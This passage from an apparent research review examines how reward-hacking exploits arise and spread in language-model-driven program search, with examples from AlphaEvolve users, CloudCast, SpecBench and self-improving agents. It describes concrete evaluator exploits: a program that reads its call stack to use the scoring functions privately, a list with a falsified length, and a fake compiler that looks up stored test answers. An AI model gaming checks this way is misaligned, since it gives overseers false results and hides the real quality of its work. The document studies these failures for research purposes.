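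The 0.005 advantage of the runs without review is weak evidence that exploits are harmless. Removing exploits takes computing time, so the runs without review produced about a third more programs on the same budget. The smaller model had no flagged exploits to remove, yet it also did worse with review, by 0.009 in one comparison and 0.024 in the other. Differences larger than 0.005 can therefore arise without any exploits.

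The best valid score is also a poor test of whether exploits damaged the search. It is the best result from either of two runs, so an exploit could have taken over one run while the other stayed free of exploits. A search could also find an excellent packing early and produce nothing but exploits afterwards. Ishibashi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2-codex matched the best human result after about 3.9 million of its 40 million tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. At the average number of tokens per program in the run without review or access to past attempts, that is about 44 programs, fewer than the 50 that must finish before programs first move between islands. Ishibashi and colleagues don't specify which condition produced this early result.

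The takeover calculations predict that, with Vesper's island settings, an exploit that every child inherited would fill all five islands within about 125 to 225 programs. The runs without review produced 452 and 742 programs, so if an exploit appeared early, it should have occupied every place in the database for at least the second half of the run. Counting the exploits among the 25 programs left in the database at the end would test this prediction, but Ishibashi and colleagues report no such count.

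The prediction could fail if a coding agent, given an exploit as its parent program and asked to pack circles, recognizes the problem and writes a legitimate program instead. Random mutation almost never does this. With such an agent, the inheritance rate would depend on the language model and its instructions, and it could be well below one even if the exploit is only a line of code. But the legitimate program would score far less than 10^10, so the search would rarely choose it as a parent.

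### Reports from AlphaEvolve users

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves, so the study is much closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is. Bäuerle and colleagues report that exploits remained a frequent failure pattern even though another model checked each experiment's design for known loopholes before it ran.

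In one case, a program produced by AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but if that function uses a list's length to count the objects in it, a program can return a list with a false length. One mathematician said that when the search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

These reports show that exploits are a regular problem for experts, but they don't include how many experiments produced one or how many programs had it. The data to find out may exist, because Bäuerle and colleagues logged the tree of candidates from every experiment, and users can follow its branches from parent to child in the interface. Reading the programs along those branches would show what share of them had an exploit and how it was passed down.

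Even those records would have gaps, because the mathematicians watched their runs and intervened. They often started with a short exploratory experiment, then restarted with a modified version after seeing the results. If they stopped a run as soon as an exploit became obvious, the exploit's share after that point is unknown. Analyzing only the runs that users allowed to continue would miss many of the fastest takeovers, while treating every interrupted run as a complete takeover would count too many.

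### CloudCast

CloudCast is a task in which programs plan cheap ways to copy data between cloud computing services. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, a cost of $99. Exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost below about $66.

The example that Sakarvadia and colleagues publish is a program written by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program inspected the chain of functions that had called it, searched it for the functions that ran the evaluation, and tried to use them to test several plans privately, instead of planning from the information it received. It would then return the plan that scored best. The researchers discovered this by reading programs, and they excluded every CloudCast score above 0.015 from their results.

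This filter ran only after the searches had finished, so exploits could become parents and push honest programs out of the population during a search. Removing the exploits afterwards gives a more accurate best score, but it doesn't recover the honest programs that the search might have found with other parents. The cutoff also misses any exploit that scores below it, such as one that mutation has partly broken.

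The same experiments show why a loss of variety is poor evidence of an exploit. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured how similar the solutions within each search were to one another, across five tasks. Variety generally fell as the searches went on, and on CloudCast it fell even in the searches with the highest scores after filtering. A language model that is repeatedly given its own best programs tends to write similar ones, whether or not those programs use an exploit.

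### Longer searches and lines of descent

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, followed thousands of attempts by language-model agents to improve code step by step. The agents could see only the public tests, while the researchers also had hidden tests. The researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if its score improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. Of the attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, 73.8 per cent met this definition, as did 46.8 per cent of attempts on a set of algorithm problems.

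The share of attempts that were hacked rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The attempts were separate, not related programs, so this increase does not show an exploit spreading through a population. The share could rise just because each agent had more time to find an exploit.

If 26.4 per cent of attempts are hacked within 10 steps, the chance of an attempt becoming hacked is about 3 per cent per step. At that constant rate, with no recovery, about 95 per cent would be hacked after 100 steps. The actual figure was much lower, perhaps because some attempts later made real progress and no longer counted as hacked, or because many tasks had no loophole that the agents could reach. The two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but following the same attempts from step 10 to step 100 could be.

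The researchers also had agents review their own work, at random or after a sudden jump in the public score. This reduced hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics-chip experiments. It didn't consistently help on the algorithm problems, and in some settings hacking increased. A jump in the score may be a good time to look for an exploit, but self-review doesn't reliably remove it.

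Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how selection affects exploits in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. They measured hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

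The runs compared here used three search rules. Linear search always continues from the latest program, so it applies no selection. Autoresearch also works on one program at a time but keeps the best one so far, which is a form of elitism. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and builds on the one with the highest score.

Stronger selection didn't consistently increase the gap. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three rules. Keeping the best program produced the largest gap with Codex, and tree search produced the largest with OpenCode. The typical gap increased late in the search under tree search and linear search, but stayed flatter when the search kept the best program. The most severe cases persisted throughout.

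The selection rule may have mattered so little because the tests were saturated. Zhao and colleagues found that every model could pass essentially all of the visible tests. Once an honest program and an exploit both have full marks, a rule based only on the score can't favour either. Selection could have made a difference earlier in the search, but it could have had little effect once scores were near their maximum.

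The gap also measures more than exploits. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that builds each feature properly and then fails to connect them also has a gap, and that may just be bad programming. Zhao and colleagues count both as hacking because the specification requires the features to work together. This makes sense for measuring how much a test score overstates quality, but it makes the gap a poor measure of how often a particular exploit spreads.

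*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) comes closest to a measurement by descent. The researchers ran a search over research agents, using a numerical grade to choose which rewritten versions of an agent to keep. They tested each agent along one line of descent on writing code for graphics chips, a type of task that the grade didn't include. The rate of reward hacking fell from earlier agents to later ones.

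The decline in cheating along this line of descent is evidence that selecting on a score doesn't necessarily make agents steadily more likely to cheat. It doesn't test whether an exploit spreads when it raises the score, because cheating on the chip tasks earned nothing in the search, so selection didn't directly favor it. The researchers also couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. And a single line of descent contains only the ancestors of a successful agent, so it wouldn't show an exploit that became common on another branch.

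### Selection pressure and exploit frequency

None of the studies described here both varies selection pressure and tracks an exploit's share of the population. So although exploits are common in these studies, none tests the central prediction of the takeover formulas, that an exploit fills the population sooner under stronger selection.

Sakarvadia and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for such a test. Their simpler searches kept up to 15 programs and removed the lowest scorer when a new one pushed the total past that limit. They compared always choosing the highest scorers as parents with proportionate selection and with what they call tournament sampling, which gives the top program half of the total weight, the next a quarter, and so on.

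Suppose one CloudCast exploit scores 0.015 and the other 14 programs score 0.0098. If the search draws a single parent, it picks the exploit every time under the first rule, half the time under the second, and about 10 per cent of the time under proportionate selection. If every child of a program with the exploit inherits it, the exploit fills the population after 14, 16 and 37 births respectively. The first two rules take almost the same time because removing the lowest scorer already strongly favours the exploit.

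The difference would be easy to see midway through a run. Twenty births after the discovery, exploits should hold all 15 places under the two stronger rules but only about four under proportionate selection. Sakarvadia and colleagues report the best scores and the variety of programs in their searches, but not how many places exploits held. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to record each program's parents, because Gemini might write the same exploit several times independently, which would make all three rules look faster than they are.

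Some newer systems keep records that would make the counting straightforward. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a search with three islands, each run by a coding agent that submits 30 programs. The archive keeps the source code and result of every submission from every island, including failures. They ran the search five times with each of three language models, which gives 1,350 programs per task. Vesper's reviewer read about 1,800 programs in its four runs with GPT-5.2-codex, so checking all 1,350 for a task is realistic.

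Tracing an exploit's descent would be harder because an agent in this system continues one conversation throughout the search and can build on any archived program. It may take an exploit from 20 submissions earlier in its conversation, or one that it read on another island, and add it to a program descended from one without exploits. Peng and colleagues keep the conversation within the model's limits by having the agent summarize its earlier work, so an exploit could even survive in that summary after every program containing it had left the population. To trace it, researchers would need to save the agents' conversations and reading history as well as the programs.
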